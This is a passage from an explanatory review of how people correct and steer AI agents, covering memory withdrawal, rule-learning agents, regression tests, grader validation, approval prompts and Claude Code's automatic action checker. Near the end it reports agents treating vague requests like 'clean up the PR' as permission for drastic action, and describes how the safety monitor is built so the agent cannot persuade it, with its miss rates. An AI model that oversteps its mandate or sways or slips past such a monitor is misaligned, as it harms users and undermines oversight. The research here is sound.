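Marking an entry as withdrawn avoids that loss. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) similarly separates what stays in storage from what may influence the next answer. Withdrawn entries can also be useful. In a case from *HabitusMem* (2026), the agent had to choose between answers that differed only in whether they relied on a preference the user had withdrawn. The agent recognised that preference in three different wordings by using the old record, which was marked as retracted and would have been unavailable if the system had deleted it.

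All this keeps more information about the user, which is wrong for someone who deletes a note about their health because they want it gone. A memory page therefore needs one command for "this is no longer true", which can leave a marked record behind, and another for "do not keep this", which should leave no record.

### Turning feedback into rules

Many corrections are instructions for how the system should behave rather than facts about the user. People often find it easier to object to a draft than to write a good rule in advance, so several research systems derive the rule from the objection. *DoubleAgents* cites two earlier examples. ConstitutionMaker, by Petridis and colleagues (2024), helps people turn plain-language comments into principles for a model. Gao and colleagues (2024) instead infer preferences from users' edits to a model's output.

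Edits take no extra effort from users, who wanted to fix the draft anyway, but they are ambiguous, as a label was for Alice's email classifier. Someone who shortens an email to a professor may prefer short emails in general, prefer them only when writing to professors, or have been in a hurry.

DoubleAgents, which Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, built and tested, is an agent for organising university seminars. It emails potential speakers, keeps track of their replies and tries to fill the available dates. It stores what it learns from the organiser in three forms:

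- **Policies** are rules in ordinary language, such as one to stop contacting a person after three unanswered emails.
- **Templates** capture the organiser's way of writing, based on past emails and on edits to new drafts.
- **Stop hooks** make the agent pause and ask when something falls outside its policies.

At each step the agent summarises progress, selects the policies that seem relevant and proposes a plan. The interface highlights the selected policies, so the organiser can see which rules the plan is based on before approving it. The agent then proposes specific actions and drafts the emails, which the organiser can also change. A dashboard shows who has replied, which dates are free and every email so far. People can rehearse the process with language models playing the speakers, which takes minutes instead of weeks and doesn't bother real speakers.

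Long and colleagues illustrate the process with an imagined organiser called Lee. He corrects the date format in one email, and the next draft uses the new format. Then a professor asks to speak over Zoom. No policy covers this, so the agent stops and asks Lee, who types "Zoom is allowed". The system answers the professor and saves a general rule that speakers may use Zoom if they request it. If a PhD student on the list later makes the same request, the agent can agree without consulting Lee.

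Lee may have meant exactly that, or he may have made an exception for a professor he was anxious to get, and his three words aren't enough to tell which. A safer design would save his answer with the question that prompted it, and show him the general rule before applying it to someone else.

### How well DoubleAgents chose its rules

The policy module works only if the agent retrieves the right rules. Long and colleagues tested this on 30 situations from their user study, comparing the agent's selections with the policies that users had approved. They varied how they described the situation to the model:

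| Description of the situation | F1 for selecting policies |
|---|---|
| Time slots only | 0.11 |
| Speakers only | 0.27 |
| Time slots and speakers | 0.27 |
| Summary of progress | 0.70 |

A short summary worked much better than raw details, and adding more raw details did not help. But with an F1 score of 0.70, the agent still regularly missed relevant policies or selected irrelevant ones. The comparison may also favour the summary method, because users approved policies that the system had shown them. If the study version already used summaries, users' choices would lean towards its selections.

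A second test measured whether the agent could recognise messages that its policies did not cover. Over 100 scenarios, its accuracy was 0.79 with instructions alone, 0.88 with examples added, and 0.93 when it also saw the current policies. These figures do not distinguish needless questions, which waste a few seconds of the organiser's time, from missed exceptions, which could lead to an email that cannot be taken back.

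### Ten people and three real events

Ten people then used DoubleAgents for an hour on each of two consecutive days, scheduling four simulated speakers on four dates. Their policies, templates and stop hooks carried over to the second day. On 7-point scales, perceived alignment rose from 5.50 to 6.12 and reliance on the system from 4.90 to 5.75 (p = 0.02). Reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88, but this change was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

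Participants' comfort with delegation depended on the stakes. Comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to almost 6.8. Comfort with letting it send them without confirmation rose from about 3 to 4.3, but remained lower than for drafting. For emails that ask a speaker to clarify something, comfort with unconfirmed sending barely changed. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside any plan or policy.

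The study had no control group, so these changes may have come from practice rather than the saved rules. Participants were using the program for a second day, and the second scheduling task was much like the first. All participants were between 21 and 30, used generative AI daily and came from the researchers' university community. Some were recruited through personal contacts.

The gains are also all self-reported. One participant said they edited less because the agent had picked up their style, and counting edits on both days could have confirmed this. Comparing drafts written with and without the saved templates would have been better, because practice with the interface could not explain a difference between them.

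Higher reliance on the agent is good only if the agent is reliable. One participant said they now skimmed the other features because they trusted the system to flag problems. Another had skimmed a reply and thought everything was settled until a flag showed otherwise. Stop hooks are meant to catch such cases, but a person who reads only the flagged messages won't see the problems the detector misses.

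Two organisers, both PhD students, later used DoubleAgents for real events. One organised a fall seminar and, months later, a spring seminar. The other organised a workshop panel. The deployments lasted 7, 12 and 4 days and involved 27 invited speakers in total. Each organiser first spent at least two hours rehearsing with simulated versions of the actual candidates. During the live events, they approved every action.

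Both organisers reported that the system fitted into their work and that they valued being able to read and edit its rules. The rules from the rehearsals covered predictable situations, but both had to keep adjusting policies and tone once real people replied. The organiser of the two seminars also had to return to the simulation. These accounts are good evidence that people can maintain written rules during real work, but with two organisers and no comparison, they cannot show how much the rules improved the agent's decisions.

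### Limiting how far a correction reaches

Lee's Zoom rule is harmless if it turns out to be too broad. Long and Chilton's SPEAR framework includes a more expensive example of the same mistake, in which a person lets an agent charge their personal card once and the permission becomes a default. Each obvious remedy catches only some of these errors.

Expiry dates suit permissions that have a natural end. For example, "use my card for this booking" can lapse when the booking is complete. Preferences often have no good expiry date, and letting a prohibition expire can be dangerous. If "never email a client without asking me" lapses after 90 days, the agent can email clients without asking, even though nobody decided to allow it. A sensible default would let permissions expire and keep prohibitions until someone removes them.

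Stating a correction's scope means writing down the cases it covers, as in "Professor Tran may speak over Zoom on 7 November". This helps most with over-broad rules and makes a memory page easier to check. But the model still has to apply the limit correctly, and the group advice in *MemSyco-Bench* shows how that can fail. For payments, it is safer to build the limit into the tool, so that the tool rejects a second charge whatever the model concludes from its notes.

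Periodic review can be automatic. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories and revises the memories. In the Pokémon experiment, Claude had noted that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. Relying on that note, it went back to an earlier part of the route three times and never reached the next city. Claude got through after a dreaming process compared the notes with the record of play and corrected the error. This is only one episode in one game, but it shows how automatic review can correct a stored mistake.

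Comparing a system's notes with past records finds notes that were wrong when the system wrote them, but it is less likely to find accurate notes about something the user no longer wants. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. The field then moved towards preprints and reports from AI companies, and for months the tool filtered out much of the most useful material. Comparing the rule with the original conversation would have confirmed that it was accurate.

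No error message appeared, and Illingworth became suspicious only when colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found. Illingworth identified the rule responsible by reading the memory file, and adds that asking the tool to describe its rules would not have exposed it.

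## Checking that a correction worked

People have to test a system's outputs to find out whether the model fails to follow a good rule or applies it to the wrong cases, because a memory file cannot show this. Many instead edit an instruction, glance at a few results and stop when these look right.

In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), twenty people wrote and revised instructions for a language model that rated the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They had no correct answers to check the model's ratings against until the end of the session, when they labelled tweets by hand. After four or more revisions, the model's accuracy against those labels had improved for only 9 of the 20.

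### Turning one failure into a test

Suppose a bank's chatbot should answer questions about finance and politely redirect all others. A customer asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses because it takes this for a question about employment. The example comes from Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. A test of the correction could go as follows:

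1. Write down the question, the chatbot's reply, what it should have done and why.
2. Collect similar cases, such as questions about credit scores that mention renting a flat or getting divorced.
3. Collect cases that must not change. A request for help with a CV should still get a polite redirection.
4. Run both sets, apply the correction and run both again. Without the first run, nobody can tell which successes are new.
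5. Keep both sets and rerun them after every model update.

Regression testing means rerunning tests after a change to check that it hasn't broken anything that worked before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a small set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents change. Two acceptable answers rarely use the same words, so the new answers are compared with the old ones for broken requirements, such as a new factual error, rather than for differences in wording.

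A new instruction can change behaviour that it doesn't mention, and it is easy to forget to test the cases that must stay the same. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) therefore recommends retesting all the existing parts of a prompt when adding a new one. If a team wants to change the model and the instructions together, *AI Assurance* (2026) advises testing the new model with the old instructions first, so that the team can tell which change caused a new failure.

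Model updates do cause such failures. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, warned that providers often update models silently, and showed in a case study of toxicity detection that a prompt can perform worse as a result. Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, compared versions of models that write Python code and found that further training on data from other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%.

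### Finding cases with a language model's help

Thinking of test cases is the slow part. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, which uses a language model to write new tests that resemble the ones a user has already accepted. AdaTest runs them through the system under test and shows the user the most likely failures. The user discards invalid tests and sorts the rest into topics, and the accepted tests guide the next round of suggestions. One user started with a sentence that a sentiment classifier handled correctly and, through this process, reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated as positive with 94% confidence.

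Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool that generates tests from templates. Twenty-four people without technical training found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they typed their own tests and saw predictions instantly. The non-technical group always used AdaTest second, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice explains at most a 2.5-fold gain.

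The non-experts looked for harmless political statements that a moderation system wrongly classified as toxic. When they wrote tests from their own political perspective, outside raters approved the tests about twice as often as when they imagined an opponent's. The people affected by a failure are better than a language model at judging which cases are realistic, though a model can supply variety.

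*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) extended the tool into AdaTest++. Users can describe in plain language the kinds of test they want, see a map of the topics covered so far, and mark a result "Not sure", which moves it to a separate folder to review later. Study participants found failures on 26 topics in two commercial models.

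Lee and Kahng's system combines finding failures with writing rules. It reads the current instruction and generates user inputs that the instruction probably handles badly. When the user marks a reply as wrong, the system asks for a reason and suggests two. It then generates three similar inputs to test whether the reason holds beyond the first case, and proposes a revised instruction. Finally, it reruns every saved case and shows the old and new replies side by side. A language model provides provisional grades, which the user can override.

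The three similar inputs are designed to keep whatever triggered the original failure, so they can show that a rule is too narrow but are less likely to show that it is too broad. To check for that, the user needs saved cases that the chatbot already handled correctly.

### Checking the automatic graders

Rerunning hundreds of cases is practical only if software does most of the grading. Some graders are ordinary code, which can count words or look for a forbidden phrase. Others are language models that apply a written criterion, and these make mistakes too.

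EvalGen, a tool by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), presented in *Who Validates the Validators?*, checks graders against a person's own grades. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several candidate graders for each criterion. While it works, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those marks. It scores agreement as

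$$A = \frac{2\,c\,(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

where c is the share of bad outputs that the graders reject (coverage) and f is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. For a system that wrote product descriptions, EvalGen's graders had c = 0.73 and f = 0.39, so A was 0.66. SPADE, an automatic system that chose its criteria without asking anyone, scored 0.54 and needed nine graders instead of four.

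On a second task, extracting information from medical calls, both systems scored only 0.48. EvalGen's graders caught about 9 of the 27 bad outputs. A correction could leave most failures in place and still pass graders like these, so showing the user c and f is one of EvalGen's most useful features.

Nine practitioners tried EvalGen and liked it as a starting point. Their ratings of how well the graders matched their own grades ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4.

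Another check is to reverse a criterion and see whether the grader reverses its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a test on 1,000 health conversations. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of pairs in the test with Gemma and 32.2% in the test with LLaMA, both open models. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the rates are low enough to suggest that the criterion often had little effect on the grader's verdict.

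### Which tools improved behaviour on unseen cases?

A tool can find many failures without helping anyone repair them. The evidence for lasting repairs is strongest for AdaTest, whose users retrain the model on the failed tests and then search for failures again. The second search matters because the first repair often overcorrects. One classifier, retrained to stop labeling neutral statements about immigration as negative, began to label hostile ones as neutral too.

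A software team used AdaTest on a model that detects tasks in emails and meeting notes. After one person had worked on it for about three hours, the model's F1 score (out of 100) rose from 51.4 to 77.3 on one new dataset and from 54.4 to 76.5 on another. The team had earlier tried adding training examples written with GPT-3, but the score reached only about 66 on both datasets.

A repair can still damage an earlier one. Khani and Ribeiro (2023) built CoDev to prevent this, as described in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*. CoDev trains a separate small model for each concept a user wants to teach, and prompts the user about cases where that model's output differs from the main model's. When the user adds a concept, CoDev checks the main model against all the earlier small models.

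In one comparison, the researchers labelled 50 sentences on which a model's answers differed before and after it learned a second concept. With AdaTest's training examples, the new concept had broken 24 of them and fixed 2. With CoDev's, it had broken 7 and fixed 5. (These are not overall error rates, because the researchers looked only at sentences where the answer had changed.)

When the first examples of product reviews were biased, CoDev also reached higher accuracy on the full range of reviews than ordinary data collection did (94.5% versus 80.7%). A model simulated the user in that experiment.

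AdaTest and CoDev changed the weights of fairly small classifiers. Lee and Kahng tested written instructions for a language model, which is closer to how most people correct a chatbot. Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea, wrote moderation rules for a campus forum and for restaurant reviews. They spent up to ten minutes on one task with the full system and on the other with a plain editor, where they had to invent their own test cases. They then labelled 20 real posts that were not among their test cases.

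| | Full system | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| Saved test cases, on average | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Share of test cases that exposed a failure | 52% | 27% |
| Versions of the instruction, on average | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| F1 against the person's own labels on the 20 posts | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 5.94 | 5.31 |

The difference in F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but Lee and Kahng describe the ratings for control as comparable. The sliders in *Steerable Chatbots* produced the same pattern.

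The study does not show which feature helped, because the plain editor lacked both the generated cases and the suggested wording. The reasons and similar cases may have helped. In a simulation with artificial users, one round of corrections raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.50 with them, but only to 0.43 without them. Lee and Kahng also do not report an F1 score for the starting instruction, so the result shows that one method beat the other, but not how much either improved the model. People labelled the posts after using the tool, so the tool may have influenced their labels as well as their rules.

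Users found EvalGen helpful for writing graders and AdaTest++ helpful for searching for failures, but neither study tested whether a system behaved better afterwards.

### How many cases are enough?

If the chatbot fails a share p of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 30 trials without a failure, the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

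$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

A perfect result on 30 cases is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The same limits apply when testing the cases that the correction must not change.

Showing that a correction reduced failures is harder when it does not remove them all. Suppose the true rate falls from 20% to 10%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this (called 80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. With different cases before and after, each sample needs

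$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 199$$

where p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.15. That makes 398 cases in all.

Rerunning the same cases usually needs fewer. Some questions are hard for both versions of the chatbot, and with two separate samples, one may contain more of these by chance. Using the same questions removes that source of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons for this reason. In symbols, if A and B are the two versions' scores on a question, then

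$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the last term grows as the two versions succeed and fail on the same questions.

The standard method for paired results that are simply right or wrong, McNemar's test, looks only at the cases whose result changed. The number of cases needed therefore depends on how many the correction breaks as well as how many it fixes. All three corrections below lower the failure rate from 20% to 10%:

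| Fixed | Broken | Cases needed, each run twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 77 |
| 14% | 4% | 139 |
| 18% | 8% | 202 |

The last row shows the case where the results before and after are unrelated, so the paired test needs no fewer cases than an unpaired one. Real systems usually fall in between. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired test.

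Few individual users will collect 77 cases, but far fewer are enough to detect a large effect. If six results change and all six are fixes, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time.

All this arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. Ten rewordings of the credit-score question give less information than ten different questions, because the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all the rewordings of a question as one unit when it estimates uncertainty.

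### When the standard moves

Even a large test set measures only what its author wanted when grading it. In the EvalGen study, people's criteria changed as they graded outputs from a task that extracted well-known names from tweets. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some participants added criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of error, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two people at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

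Some of this is learning, but relaxing a criterion to fit the model's output can also hide a failure. Trying to stay consistent can distort grades too. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to match their earlier grades.

People's standards also shift over longer periods. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They included only models that never changed. In 14 model pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The same voters became harsher over time. The data contain no prompt text, so the researchers could control for harder questions only through labels such as complexity and subject.

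During 2024, however, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. People had become harder to satisfy, but their preferences between answers had not changed.

A correction can also look better than it was if raters' standards change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, and tuned the system to the first round's ratings before the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the score of an unchanged, human-written idea included in both rounds rose by 0.44. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain was not real. The data don't settle this, because the rise in the unchanged idea's score could be chance, and the difference after correcting for it could lie anywhere from −0.77 to 0.45.

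If the bank decides next year that its chatbot should help with salary negotiations, an old test that requires a redirection will count good answers as failures. The easiest remedy is to save the wording and date of the criterion with each grade. Evaluators can then tell whether a drop in the score came from the chatbot or from the new criterion, and the record makes it harder to excuse failures by loosening a criterion without anyone noticing. But scores from before and after the change still can't be compared.

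Regrading the old cases makes the comparison valid again. Shankar and colleagues point to teachers, who revise a marking scheme as they see more students' work and then regrade the earlier papers. Regrading takes more effort, but only the cases affected by the new criterion need it. A grade can also change when the standard has not, because people grade inconsistently. The researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed only moderately with their own earlier ratings.

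A third option is to use separate sets of cases for developing a rule and for testing it. People explore the first set freely, changing their criteria as they learn, and keep the second unseen until they have settled on a rule. This guards against the overfitting that misled the people editing the film-review classifier. The second set can still become outdated, and it no longer counts as unseen once someone has used its results to revise the rule.

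These remedies solve different problems, so a careful tester would combine them. The tester can check whether a correction helped by saving the old outputs on unseen cases, shuffling them with the new ones, and grading them all blind in one sitting under the current criterion. Any shift in standards then affects both versions equally. The result still depends on what the tester wants that day, before anyone has experienced the correction's effects.

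## Steering an agent while it works

Tests on saved cases can show how an agent usually behaves, but they cannot take back an email that it has already sent. The person using an agent may therefore need to direct it before and during the work as well as afterwards. If someone asks an agent to arrange a trip, they can step in at six points:

| Point of control | What it can catch | What it costs |
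|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | A misread goal or a missing step, before anything happens | Reading and thinking at the start, and the risk of spoiling a good plan |
| Answering a question | A preference that the request left out | An interruption, while the agent waits |
| Approving an action | A harmful step just before it happens | One decision per action, made with less and less attention |
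| Interrupting | A wrong turn in progress | Someone has to be watching |
| Rewinding | An early mistake that spoiled later steps | Finding the mistake and repeating the work |
| Reviewing the result | Errors visible in the finished work | Time to check, and it is too late for actions that cannot be undone |

### When to act and when to ask

An agent should ask enough questions to prevent avoidable mistakes, but not so many that it wastes people's time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treated deciding when to ask as a problem of expected value. Its program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

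Leaving out the option of asking, let b be what the user gains from a wanted action and c what they lose from an unwanted one. Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is above

$$p^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If opening the calendar saves 10 seconds when the user wants it and wastes 5 when they don't, LookOut should open it when the probability that they want it is above 33%. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted opening wastes 30 seconds, the threshold rises to 75%.

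Asking the user usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but it also helps less than immediately taking the right one. LookOut therefore uses two thresholds for the probability that the user wants an action. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two and acts above the upper one. Users could set both thresholds.

An agent that has accepted a task mostly has to choose between asking and going ahead. Suppose it is about to book a hotel, and q is the chance that the booking is wrong. A wrong booking takes the traveller 20 minutes to fix, so going ahead takes an average of 20q minutes of the traveller's time. Answering a question takes 1 minute and prevents the mistake, provided the traveller always spots a wrong booking. The agent should therefore ask when q is above 1/20, or 5%.

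People don't always spot the error, though. If they catch only a share d of wrong bookings, the rest still cost 20 minutes each, and asking is worthwhile only when

$$1 + 20q(1-d) < 20q, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{1}{20d}$$

For a traveller who catches half the errors, the threshold is 10%. An agent should ask a careless person fewer questions, because a question that people answer without thinking takes time and prevents few errors. Making questions easier to answer well is a better remedy than asking fewer. For example, "Book the Grand for 3 to 5 May, no refunds?" gives the traveller more to check than "Proceed?"

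The agent can also make its mistakes easier to correct. Horvitz recommended that an uncertain system do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. A travel agent could similarly reserve a refundable room. If cancelling takes 2 minutes instead of 20, a question that takes 1 minute is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 50%, even for a traveller who catches every error.

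Estimating q is the hard part. *Magentic-UI* (2025), on a Microsoft prototype for web tasks, notes the lack of reliable data for tuning an agent to interrupt users at the right moments. By trying out the system, its developers arrived at a rule that the agent should ask the user only to clarify the task, or to help after the other agents have failed.

### Editing the plan

A plan is a good place to make corrections because the agent has not yet done anything. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much this helps. In a simulation, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting alarms, with an agent running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Some could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

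Editing a flawed plan occasionally let the agent complete its task. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, but its plan for the currency task put two transactions into a single step. The agent never completed this task when people could not edit the plan, but succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could.

On the three tasks where the plan was already right, people's edits made it worse on average. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the agent then ran on its own. Across all six tasks, people with both kinds of control did about as well as people with neither (56% and 54%). Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

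Edits to news profiles and classifiers showed the same pattern: they improved poor starting points and damaged good ones. People also had trouble telling good plans from flawed ones. Among those who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted each of the three flawed plans. A current model would probably write better plans for these tasks, so people's edits would be less likely to help and more likely to do harm.

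Some errors arise only when an agent carries out its plan, so people cannot catch them by checking the plan beforehand. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but when the agent chose among the itineraries it had found, it often picked one that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, letting them check each action raised success from 6% to 23%.

A person might therefore want to keep changing the plan as results come in. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a document editor that lets researchers do this. Each step of a plan is assigned to either the agent or the researcher. For example, the agent might search for papers and the researcher might pick the important ones. The researcher can correct one step's output before the next step uses it, or change an earlier step and rerun the steps after it.

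Sixteen researchers used the editor and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, to work on open questions from their own projects. They rated the editor easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat, p = 0.005). In the editor, they spent more of the session changing the agent's output (15%, compared with 3% in chat) and less time just reading it. But they rated the two systems equally useful, and nobody independently judged whether the editor led to better research.

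Seven of the researchers then used the editor for a week. In the lab, most had given the agent every step, partly out of curiosity and because time was short. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and working out the core idea. A single lab session can overstate how much people want to delegate.

### Questions, and who answers them

People reading a plan may not notice what it leaves out, but a question can draw their attention to the gap. DoubleAgents' stop hooks do this when a situation falls outside the system's rules.

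Magentic-UI's developers tested how much occasional help from a user improves the agent's performance on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning. Language models played the user. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with help from a stronger model than its own, and 51.9% with help from a model that had a human-written plan for solving each task.

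The agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the stronger model and 10% with the informed helper. These questions may not explain all of the gains, because the simulated user also commented on the agent's plan and supplied the final answer when the agent had none. The informed helper supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. The simulated user was also always available, so the test shows that the agent can benefit from good help, but not how often real people would provide it.

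Another approach is to ask the person many questions before the agent builds anything. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for people who want a website but could not write a professional specification for one. The method divides the job into a tree of topics, such as the site's main functions and its business rules. For each topic, the person chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses the answers to revise the remaining topics, then writes a requirements document.

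To test the method, the researchers used language models to write 37 target documents based on real websites. They then measured the share of each target's requirements that appeared in the new document:

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Open-ended dialogue | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

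Structured questions gave the best results with all three models, but their advantage varied widely. The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, is the gain over open-ended dialogue for Gemini, whose documents were worse after dialogue than with no conversation. The gain over no conversation was 19%. For Claude, structured questions beat dialogue by 9% and no conversation by 4%.

The feedback in this test came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model playing a non-expert. It could consult the target document, so its answers always followed a fixed intention. Real people may discover what they want only when they see a draft, as participants in the criteria-drift study did. Zhou and colleagues also hired one human non-expert, who worked through 10 cases using requirements the researchers supplied. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but the researchers did not compare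 the result with ordinary dialogue.

They also trained the model that asks the questions, penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, or to 0.559 when they added rewards based on the target document. They warn that an early misunderstanding can influence later questions and lead the system steadily towards the wrong goal. For instance, someone who chooses "simple layout" to save time might then not be asked about features they need.

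### Approving each action

Approval prompts come just before an action, so they are most useful for steps that are hard to undo. Magentic-UI's developers label some actions, such as scrolling, as always reversible, and the agent takes these without asking. It always asks before actions they label as irreversible, such as uploading a file. For uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether the user needs to approve.

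Twelve people who tried the prototype generally wanted to approve payments, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Some also wanted to be able to change a proposed action, rather than only approve or reject it.

Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or modifying files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of its permission requests. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad, so this rate does not prove that users were careless.

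In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each encountered only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured by comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but the detection rate would have to be several times higher for routine approval to look like a strong safeguard.

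In the hotel example, the agent should question a person who catches 13.6% of errors only when the chance of error exceeds 37%. If the person catches only 5%, the threshold reaches 100%, so a question is never worth the minute it takes. Many prompts could still be worthwhile in practice, because clicking "approve" takes seconds and deleting a database does far more harm than wasting 20 minutes. But for the same prompt length and the same harm from an error, the chance of error must be 20 times as high to justify asking someone who catches 5% of errors as to justify asking someone who catches them all.

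In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A second model reviews actions that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation of such a check. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the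 PR" (a proposed set of code changes), as permission for drastic action.

The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says that it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### What people do as they gain experience

Someone who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, before the automatic check became the default, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

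More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or correct something, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). These counts do not measure whether Claude asked at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons for both its stops and people's interruptions.

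Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving actions to actively monitoring the work. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a second analysis covering about 400,000 sessions, offers some support for this reading. When a session ran into trouble, users rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%.

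On average, people also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone can leave the details to an agent and still pay attention to the direction of the work.

This evidence is indirect because "expertise" here means knowledge of the task, not practice in supervising agents. Claude also rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert.

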